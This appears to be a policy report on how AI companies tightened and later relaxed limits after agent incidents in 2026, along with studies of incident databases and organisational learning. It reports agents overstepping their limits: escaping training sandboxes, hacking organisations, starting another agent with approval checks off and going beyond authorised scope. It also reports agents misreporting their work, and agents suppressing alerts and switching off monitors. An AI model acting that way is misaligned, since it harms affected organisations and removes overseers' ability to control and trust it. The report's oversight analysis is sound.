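| What OpenAI stopped | Length | What was new at the restart | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a model built for long tasks, before the August pause | Until new monitoring was ready | A monitor can pause a session until the user reviews it | OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools |
| Research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, from late July | Varied by job; many were still paused on 18 August | Stronger isolation, job by job | Isolation since tightened |
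| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, announced 18 August | Two weeks | Hardened systems, wider monitoring, a 30-minute rule for serious alerts | Monitoring covers more than it did in August |
| The largest planned training run, until 28 August | More than ten days | Smaller runs first, to check behaviour and safeguards | OpenAI says it requires a safety review before each stage |
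| Training of the most capable models, after an escape on 20 September | At most 11 days, to 1 October | No live internet during training | In force, with no end date |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved 28 September | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November with tighter cybersecurity limits | Superseded |

In the first pause, which was unrelated to Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its staff from using a model designed for long tasks after the model took actions nobody had asked for. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company found the model remembered instructions less reliably as a session went on, and changed its training. When staff got the model back, a monitor could pause a session, and the user then decided whether the model should continue. The user's approval was needed only when something looked suspicious, much as Claude Code's auto mode returns some decisions to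 a person. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new controls caught far more of the bad actions. In one example, the model started a second coding agent in YOLO mode, with approval checks off.

The two general halts in training, in August and September, lasted at most 25 days in total, or about a fifth of the time between OpenAI's admission on 21 July and the end of November. This excludes the hold on the largest run and the research jobs that waited longer, so the total disruption was greater, but OpenAI has not published a figure for it.

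### What the August pause covered

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and tbreak points out that the pause did not affect the models customers were already using.

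OpenAI said it slowed down partly because of the attack. It also cited preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. It had reached that conclusion about Astra on 7 August. The first stop in research work, immediately after the attack, was clearly a response to it. The August pause might have happened without the attack, though probably not in the same form, because the monitoring OpenAI then added closely matches the monitors that, by its account, were missing in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework.

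The monitoring now covered all tool-using training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to stop the run if they can't. Unlike an approval gate, this rule lets the agent keep going until a person stops it, which may take about an hour. That would have been too slow to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but the Hugging Face attack lasted days, so stopping it after an hour could have prevented most of it. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down runs automatically in severe cases, but in August this was still a plan.

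OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. Like Amazon's code reviews, it takes ongoing resources, which managers could cut by checking fewer runs or using monitors that need less computing power. So far OpenAI has instead expanded monitoring, and by November it covered most uses of its frontier models, inside and outside the company.

Gina Neff, who runs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but said the details and follow-through mattered. A second escape soon tested whether OpenAI would follow through.

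### The September escape and the internet ban

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training escaped again. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agent reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error that gave the model limited access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

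*OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, from the Russian news site The Insider, links the pause instead to a series of reports of agents getting out of control. Shortly before the pause, the public had learned that OpenAI agents collecting data from American government websites had gone beyond their tasks. Both may have contributed, but OpenAI's correction, disconnecting the models from the internet, fits the training escape much better.

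OpenAI wrote in August that it was building network controls so that a single breach would not give an agent unauthorised internet access. The September escape shows that OpenAI had resumed training before its defences could withstand an ordinary mistake in the settings. It does not prove that the finished design failed, because OpenAI was still installing the controls at the time.

When OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, models in training no longer had access to the live internet. The company announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that OpenAI built, where agents can still use a browser, write code and operate a computer without reaching real websites. OpenAI also limits which agents may communicate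 with each other.

The ban mostly strengthens containment. In July many of the agents had no permission to use the internet, so for them the change reinforced an existing barrier without reducing their freedom inside it. The ban does limit autonomy in training runs that used to have live access, though the stored pages are meant to let agents keep practising the skills they need to browse and use apps for customers.

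There is strong evidence that incidents caused the ban. Business Standard describes it as a response to earlier breaches, it addresses the kind of failure that occurred, and OpenAI had allowed some connections to remain after July for jobs such as logging and authentication. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents attack the new defences, and they found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services. The company fixed the flaws, tightened the network further and notified the suppliers. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software relies on, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI.

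OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) restated the ban on 18 November. It won't be clear until October 2027 whether the ban passes the twelve-month test. OpenAI plans to keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company did not explain what those improvements would look like. Without a stated standard, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether a later relaxation is justified. OpenAI also describes live access as unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", which leaves room for exceptions in testing, where the July attack took place.

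OpenAI's approach also somewhat supports the possibility that corrections make it easier to grant further autonomy. The company uses its strongest models to attack its own defences, and expects models soon to do most of its security work, including defence against other models. This is sensible because people cannot read the output of thousands of agents quickly enough to stop an attack. But OpenAI is responding to one group of agents getting out of control partly by giving other agents a larger role, and those agents also need supervision.

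### A shelved model and its replacement

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company was dissatisfied with the model's performance at "staying within scope and authorization" and with how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An agent exceeding its authority had caused the Hugging Face incident, so the decision addressed the fault behind that incident, although a developer could have shelved such a model without any earlier incident. OpenAI held back only the largest model and still sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

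GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, fifty days after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost per task. OpenAI restricted a wider range of risky cybersecurity requests from users. It also classed the model as the first publicly released one to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

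The restriction on hacking requests protects against misuse by customers, but it does little about an agent that exceeds its instructions on an ordinary job, which is why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results in coding and computer use, which people hand to agents. If the new model stays within its authority more reliably, the fifty-day delay was useful and giving the model more work is reasonable. If it doesn't, OpenAI delayed a risky release by seven weeks and then sold a more capable product at a lower price.

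### Safety cases and outside checks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power use them. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models gain new abilities unpredictably, which makes the argument hard to complete.

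By 18 November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and from there to customers. These reviews would constrain OpenAI if they could stop a model from advancing. But OpenAI can hardly have reached the standard it had described as a distant goal in just seven weeks, so "safety case" probably means something less demanding here than it does for an aircraft.

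The reviewers also belong to OpenAI. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outsiders have had some access. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the July investigation, and METR and Redwood Research piloted a review of OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in the year. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported finding several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified this.

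That finding matters more than the number of flaws suggests, because OpenAI relies increasingly on monitoring as its models gain wider access. In early October, OpenAI had itself reported that agents used by its employees could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these failures. Still, METR and Redwood can recommend changes to its safeguards but cannot keep a model off the market.

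### Anthropic's halt and its delay

On 30 July 2026 OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, disclosed that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown its model Claude hacking three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic halted evaluations that month. The halt was a clear case of corrective tightening, but like OpenAI's first stops it was temporary.

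Anthropic's more expensive step came in November, when it postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend) and to protect the model from theft. He added that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused the delay.

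If Amodei is right, the delay was not corrective tightening. His account is plausible, because better protection against theft has little to do with an agent leaving its test environment. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that pressure on the industry had grown after months of reports about AI models evading instructions, including Anthropic's. A company can respond to pressure created by incidents without having a particular one in mind. The delay therefore fits poorly with a strict reactive brake view, but it is not clear evidence against it.

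The delay also does not restrict what existing Claude models may do. Anthropic had meanwhile planned to make auto mode the default in more of its apps. Two smaller measures come closer to autonomy limits. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic held back full internal deployment of an advanced model while it did more testing and strengthened monitoring. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve later ones.

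Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though totals like this include both trivial and serious problems. He may extend the delay if the work has not produced adequate results by January, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, will decide for itself whether the results are adequate.

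### How long one company can wait

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by three months. A two-week pause uses up about a sixth of that lead, and a six-week delay uses up almost half. After three months the lead is gone, and a company that never paused may be training the most advanced model. On this argument, a careful company that stops for long enough loses its influence over how the technology develops.

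The events of November fit the argument. While Anthropic's pre-training was on hold, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and advertised a 5.5-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same professional benchmark. But rivalry did not stop either company from pausing, and investors did not abandon OpenAI after its well-publicised pauses. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had also put off its stock-market listing until the following year. Anthropic's record share sale, which raised $81 billion, is weaker evidence of investors' patience, because the company went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay.

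The argument is also convenient for the companies that make it. They can use it to justify keeping every pause short, however long the safety work needs, and outsiders can't check how far ahead a company is. Leads can also shrink or grow for other reasons, such as access to chips, so it is easy to overstate how much a pause of a few weeks would reduce a company's lead.

Amodei proposes a law that would bind everyone. He still considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Instead, he wants governments to block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. He also suggests a legally required pause of 60 to 90 days, compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed firms, and independent evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies.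 A common pause would remove most of the disadvantage to an American company that waits, but it would help less against Chinese competitors. A company that has already slowed down also gains if the law slows its rivals.

### Pressure from governments

Federal investigations and pending bills in Congress have not yet forced any developer to restrict its models. The accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company could abandon its promises without breaking the law.

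States have pushed harder, with fifteen demanding that OpenAI explain itself, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition said OpenAI had released the model behind the attack, but it was an internal research model that the public could not use.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, almost four months after the company admitted its part in the attack. Unlike Cruise, OpenAI needed no state permit for its tests, so Bonta had no permit to suspend. He sued instead under a general law against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI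 tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The state names two OpenAI entities and cites 80 incidents, so the penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted each incident as one violation by each entity. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements separately, but for a company of OpenAI's size, the order matters more than the penalties. It could, for example, turn the ban on internet access during training into a duty that OpenAI could not drop on its own. No court has ruled on any of the claims, and OpenAI may change its rules several times before one does.

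OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. AP reports that he also listed steps the company had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office, which complains that the company has not answered its detailed questions. Bonta had opened a formal investigation before he sued. The L.A. Times dates his subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October.

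Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. Besides Anthropic's three cases, KTVU lists an attack by Meta's Muse model during a test and three by Google's Gemini in May. Google disclosed the Gemini attacks in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Pusateri's reply is weaker against the more specific charge that OpenAI missed warnings in its own systems, since the company has admitted that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

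The number of incidents is not enough to compare OpenAI with the other companies. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK explains that these are more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its count may be higher because its agents were less reliable, because it ran more of them, or because it searched its records more thoroughly than its rivals did. A fair comparison would need the same definition of an incident at every company and the number of runs each one examined, which Anthropic gave for its own review.

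## Studies of many incidents, and of people and organisations after a failure

The seven cases described so far all drew wide attention, and some change followed each one, so they cannot show how often an AI system causes harm and nothing changes. To find out, researchers have gone through public databases and recorded what followed each of several hundred incidents. Others have studied how people and organisations behave after a failure, which may explain why caution fades.

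### How often harm leads to a restriction

The largest count is in *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which covers all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a volunteer-run public record of incidents and controversies involving AI. The researchers read the entries and drew up a list of ten kinds of response, from public outcry to new laws. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to go through each incident's summary and linked news articles and mark which responses had occurred.

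| Response | Incidents | Share | Who acted most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the responsible party | 541 | 51.0% | AI companies |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | Regulators |
| Lawsuit or other legal complaint | 176 | 16.6% | Affected users |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | AI companies |
| Fine, ban, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% | Regulators |
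| Change to the AI's design | 112 | 10.6% | AI companies |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% | General public |
| Change of law or company policy | 79 | 7.5% | Regulators |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | AI companies |
| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% | AI companies |

One incident can appear in several rows. Xiao and colleagues count recalls and removals, redesigns, policy changes and withdrawals as reform. They found at least one of these in 28 per cent of incidents, though another passage of their paper gives 22 per cent. AI companies made statements in 489 incidents but changed a design in only 109. Some statements were denials. For example, when Tesla was sued over a crash, it released vehicle logs to suggest the driver was at fault.

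The study did not measure autonomy, so its categories fit this report's question only loosely. LinkedIn's revision of a name-prediction algorithm to reduce gender bias counts as a design change, but it did not affect what the software could do without a person. Several of the new laws ban sexual deepfakes, which are fake images or videos made with AI. Tesla's removal of an "Assertive" driving mode from about 50,000 cars did limit autonomy, but the study records it as a recall, and it lists a five-year ban on facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid as a penalty. The share of incidents that led to an autonomy limit is therefore probably well below 28 per cent, but the table does not give the figure.

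The machine coding adds some uncertainty. Human coders checked 200 cases, 20 for each kind of response, half with the response and half without it. The model agreed with them 87 per cent of the time on whether the response had occurred. Errors at that rate could seriously distort the counts of rare responses. For withdrawals, the model got 17 of 20 cases right. If it had wrongly reported a withdrawal in 15 per cent of the incidents without one, it would have found more than 150 withdrawals instead of 47, so it must have made few errors of that kind across the whole set. If its three mistakes were all missed withdrawals, out of the ten checked, the true share of withdrawals would be about 6 per cent, which is still small.

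The reliance on news reports is harder to correct for. Companies seldom announce internal changes, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted remedies for this reason. Amazon's two-review rule, for example, became public only through a leak. If most owners who lose data tighten their agents' permissions without telling anyone, the true rate of restriction could be much higher than the rate in the table.

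There is also a bias in the other direction, because journalists tend to cover the most harmful or controversial failures, which are also the most likely to attract a regulator's attention. Ordinary failures that never reach the news may lead to fewer limits. Without a sample of unreported incidents, it is impossible to say which bias is larger.

The study also records whether a response happened, but not whether it lasted. Xiao and colleagues observe that a company does not have to explain a withdrawal or keep it in place, and that a similar feature may return in modified form. Their data therefore do not show whether any of the 47 withdrawals was still in place after twelve months.

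### Who answers for an incident

The AI Incident Database also relies mainly on news reports. In 2023 its editors began marking reports that contained a response from a system's developer or from the organisation using it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the database as it stood in March 2025, with 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The editors had marked 163 reports on 48 incidents. Richards and her colleagues found that only five of these reports were official responses that the responsible organisation had volunteered. Most of the others described actions by victims, campaigners or lawmakers, or quoted a company answering a journalist.

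One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Another came from the maker of a security robot that had run into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies said they would learn from what had happened, but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

Xiao and colleagues' larger study found 541 statements and Richards and colleagues found five official responses, but the two teams counted different things. Xiao and colleagues included denials and remarks to the press, while Richards and colleagues counted only proactive acknowledgements in reports that volunteer editors had already marked. Both results are consistent with companies often commenting on an incident but rarely saying publicly what they changed.

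In the database, editors marked a response less often when responsibility was clear. The same organisation had developed and used the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a marked response. Incidents in which nobody knew who was responsible made up 9.4 per cent of the total and 29 per cent of those with a marked response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the marked responses came from people demanding action, such as parents at a New Jersey school where pupils had circulated fake nude images of girls. Only 48 incidents had a marked response, so a handful of cases could shift these percentages, which also partly reflect what editors chose to mark.

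Richards and colleagues suggest that the victim's power matters more to how a company responds. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended ordinary users, but opened an investigation within a month of a later incident that harmed an organisation. The two incidents were several years apart, and they call the evidence tentative. If they are right, a business like PocketOS can expect a stronger response from an AI vendor than a private user who loses family photographs can.

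One of their examples resembles what happened at Replit and Railway. After using facial recognition, Detroit's police made three false arrests and lost a lawsuit. In response, the department added safeguards while defending the technology's benefits.

### A suspension that looked like a rise in risk

Neither count shows whether a correction reduced harm. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, approached this problem with methods that health agencies use to track epidemics from incomplete case reports. They tested the methods on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision during testing within ten days, and their total miles every year. This let them compare press-based records with more reliable data. The press-based records were 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014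 and February 2025.

One study examined 17 events that might have changed the risk: three fatal crashes, eight actions by regulators, three company decisions and three launches. It compared the level of incidents in the six months before and after each event. With 17 comparisons, there is a good chance that at least one will look significant by luck, and after a standard correction for this, none was significant. Eight of the events should have reduced incidents, but incidents fell after only three of them and rose after four.

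The data were too sparse for this result to give much support to the no-force view, even though eleven of the events were actions by regulators or companies and none had a detectable effect. The database contained no incidents in 57 per cent of months and never more than four in one month. Even a rise in incidents of almost two standard deviations after a 2017 federal policy did not pass the test for an effect.

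Abraham and colleagues offer another explanation: companies react too quickly for the method to detect their response. Uber stopped testing within nine days of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, so the crash and the halt fall in the same month. The method gives both the same score, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations, which wrongly implies that the crash made the roads safer. A fast, effective response is a plausible reading of that case, but the test cannot distinguish it from an ineffective response or a shortage of data.

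In the press-based data, incidents rose by 0.37 standard deviations after Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Judging by how much the monthly counts vary, that is about two extra incidents over six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute this apparent rise to a surge in press coverage. Waymo's start of driverless service in San Francisco in March 2022 has exactly the same score, so the measure does not distinguish a launch from a shutdown.

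California's collision records show that Cruise reported six to eight collisions a month before its suspension and near zero afterwards. A statistical method for finding abrupt shifts in a series also found a break in Cruise's record within three months of the suspension, but none at that point in the press-based series.

The press-based and state counts also differ beyond Cruise. Over the 85 months that Abraham and colleagues compared, the correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. When the researchers assigned each month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion", the two sources matched in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

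Cruise's collisions fell after its cars stopped driving without a person, which gave them far fewer chances to hit anything, so the fall does not show that the cars had become safer. A suspension prevents collisions by reducing driving, but those collisions may reappear elsewhere if a competitor takes over the passengers, as Waymo largely did. Judging the effect on the public would require collision and mileage figures for every company, before and after the suspension. California collects both, although its mileage figures in this study run only from December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, press-reported incidents per million miles appeared to decline, but the trend was not significant. The rate is also rough, because the miles come from California and some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

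No public body collects equivalent figures for coding agents. Anyone studying whether Railway's 48-hour delay reduced losses would have to rely on news reports, forum posts and whatever the vendors chose to publish. The Cruise result suggests that such data could show no effect, or the wrong one, even after a complete shutdown. Studies that find no drop in press-reported AI incidents after a correction are therefore weak evidence that the correction failed.

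Reading the reports worked better than counting them. By tracking which companies appeared in the database and where, Abraham and colleagues could identify Cruise's arrival in California and its exit without using the state's records. Their study of deepfakes shows how much a result can depend on adjustments for other factors. Risk fell significantly, by 1.78 standard deviations, after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, while later measures such as the EU's AI Act had no effect or seemed to increase it. But deepfake incidents did not become less common, averaging 0.2 a month before July 2020 and 0.3 a month over the next 20 months. Risk fell only relative to what the researchers' model predicted from the popularity of deepfake software and public interest in the subject.

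Abraham and colleagues conclude that a limit needs somebody it can be imposed on. A regulator can order a company to take its vehicles off the road, but thousands of anonymous people hold copies of deepfake tools. Coding agents fall between these cases. A few companies supply most of the leading models and could quickly change a default, but users can switch off many controls or run an openly available model on their own computers.

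### After people see an algorithm err

Unlike incident records, experiments can isolate the effect of a failure. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. People who had seen the model forecast had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

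Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the result to participants losing confidence more quickly in a model than in a person who made the same mistake. The study is good evidence that individuals become less willing to delegate after seeing an error. This reluctance doesn't necessarily improve decisions, since many participants gave up the better forecaster and could expect to earn less.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers have often cited this finding as evidence about how frequently people use algorithms in general, although it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err. They argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible if people start with a good deal of trust in software and lose it when they watch it fail.

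This may not carry over well to AI agents. Most people who use coding agents have only read about one deleting a database, if they have heard of it at all, and a news story about a stranger's company is probably less persuasive than an error on one's own screen. Refusing the algorithm was also easy in the experiment, since a human forecast was available instead. A programmer who gives up an agent may have to do hours of extra work every day. Grigorev saw an agent destroy his own data and still did not want to give up the time it saved him.

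Agents also make different kinds of errors from forecasting models. A forecasting model is slightly wrong most of the time, so people see mistakes within minutes of watching it. An agent may complete hundreds of tasks before it does something disastrous, and by then the user has a long record of success to weigh against one failure. The experiment also measured a choice that people made soon after seeing the errors, so it cannot show whether they would have returned to the model a month later. A closer test would follow people who rely on an agent for real work, let it fail, and record how much they delegate over the following weeks.

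There is some evidence that people return to an algorithm when they have some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly, and that this control made its known errors easier to accept.

An approval prompt gives a user of an AI agent that kind of control. If a company adds one after an incident, customers may become willing to delegate again whether or not the prompt catches many errors. In Anthropic's test, people let most of the dangerous commands through. Such a prompt could restore far more confidence than safety, and people might then use the agent more than they did before the incident. Corrections may make autonomy easier to grant, but here the added trust would not rest on added protection. This is an inference from forecasting experiments, in which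 people did not have to make adjustments within nine seconds.

### Near misses

Most failures of AI systems probably do no harm, because somebody notices in time or the system happens to be working on something unimportant. These near misses could provide warnings without the harm, but experiments by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people tend to count them as successes. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a space mission about as favourably when the mission escaped damage by luck as when it went smoothly, and more harshly when it failed, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three cases. In another, people who knew that a Mars rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive it into the next one, although the risk was the same.

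The missions were imaginary, but the pattern fits Rehberger's complaint about AI vendors and helps explain how the drift Vaughan described at NASA can begin with individual judgements. It also fits OpenAI's decision to resume testing after the leaks it noticed before the Hugging Face attack.

An organisation can counter this habit by recording and analysing near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries do this systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Definitions of an incident also conflict. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which companies must report, both require actual harm.

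California's law on advanced AI goes a little further by requiring developers to report some dangers before anyone is hurt, as well as several kinds of actual harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This covers only extreme dangers. An agent that tried and failed to delete a customer's database would not qualify, and the PocketOS deletion probably would not either.

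Automatic monitoring would not find every near miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Somebody had noticed those failures, but when an agent does something dangerous and nothing visible follows, nobody has a reason to report it.

Near misses matter most when a manager is deciding whether to relax a limit. Suppose the shop with the refund agent has made a clerk approve every refund above £100, and after six months it has not paid a forged claim above that amount. That record reflects the clerk's checks as well as the agent's decisions, so it doesn't prove that the agent has become reliable enough to raise the threshold. If the clerk rejected 40 of the 2,000 refunds the agent proposed, the agent is still wrong about one time in 50, and the clerk's checks have prevented the losses.

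If a careful clerk rejected none of the 2,000 refunds, the case for relaxing the limit is much stronger, but the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 670, at 95 per cent confidence. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a wrong refund costs. Amazon could make the same calculation from the changes its reviewers rejected, and OpenAI from the alerts its monitors raised. An organisation that records only actual losses can't tell whether a limit is preventing more of them or is no longer needed.

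### How organisations forget

People who made a rule after a disaster eventually leave or turn to other problems. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found that a serious error pushes a company towards safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency and innovation. Those goals still matter to the business, so pressure to return to them builds up, and the company drifts back to them until another serious error starts the cycle again.

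University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) gives NASA and the oil company BP as examples. According to the university, earlier researchers had argued that organisations either learn from mistakes or don't. The study instead proposes a cycle in which an organisation can learn properly and still lose the lesson. If so, a limit that passes the twelve-month test may fail a few years later.

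Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* lists staff turnover, reorganisation, new leaders, and complacency after a long time without incidents as reasons organisations forget safety lessons. In the same article, Polidoro warns that "a period of no serious errors is not justification for weakening focus on safety". He is right if errors stopped only because of the limit. His rule is too strict if an organisation has separate evidence that the system has improved, because never relaxing limits would leave it with rules for machines it no longer uses.

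Later researchers built the cycle into a computer simulation. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* concludes that how long an organisation takes to respond to an error strongly affects how well it learns in later cycles. Its culture also matters, particularly how it divides resources between innovation and safety. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are a hypothesis about real companies and not new evidence for the cycle.

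The causes of forgetting are easy to find at companies that use or build AI. Amazon cut jobs in the months around its outages, so some of the people who best understood the failures may have left. AI companies also replace their models every few months. A team that has learned how one model misbehaves may reasonably decide that the lesson does not apply to the next, and sometimes the team will be right.

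The cycle may affect some corrections more than others. Railway's 48-hour delay works whether or not anybody at the company remembers PocketOS, because it is part of the software. A senior engineer's review depends on the engineer still caring about the reason for it. Forgetting should therefore weaken approval gates sooner than containment fixes. This would help explain why containment fixes have lasted better in several of the cases, along with vendors' commercial reasons for preferring them. But the developers of a software control can still remove it in a later update.

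The theory fits OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 less well. The September escape came too soon after the Hugging Face attack for anyone to have forgotten the attack. The cycle also depends on a quiet period between serious errors, and AI companies had few quiet periods in 2026. Frequent incidents may keep managers thinking about safety for longer than a single disaster would. OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training is more likely to come under pressure after a long period without escapes, when it still slows researchers down but fewer of them remember the reason for it.
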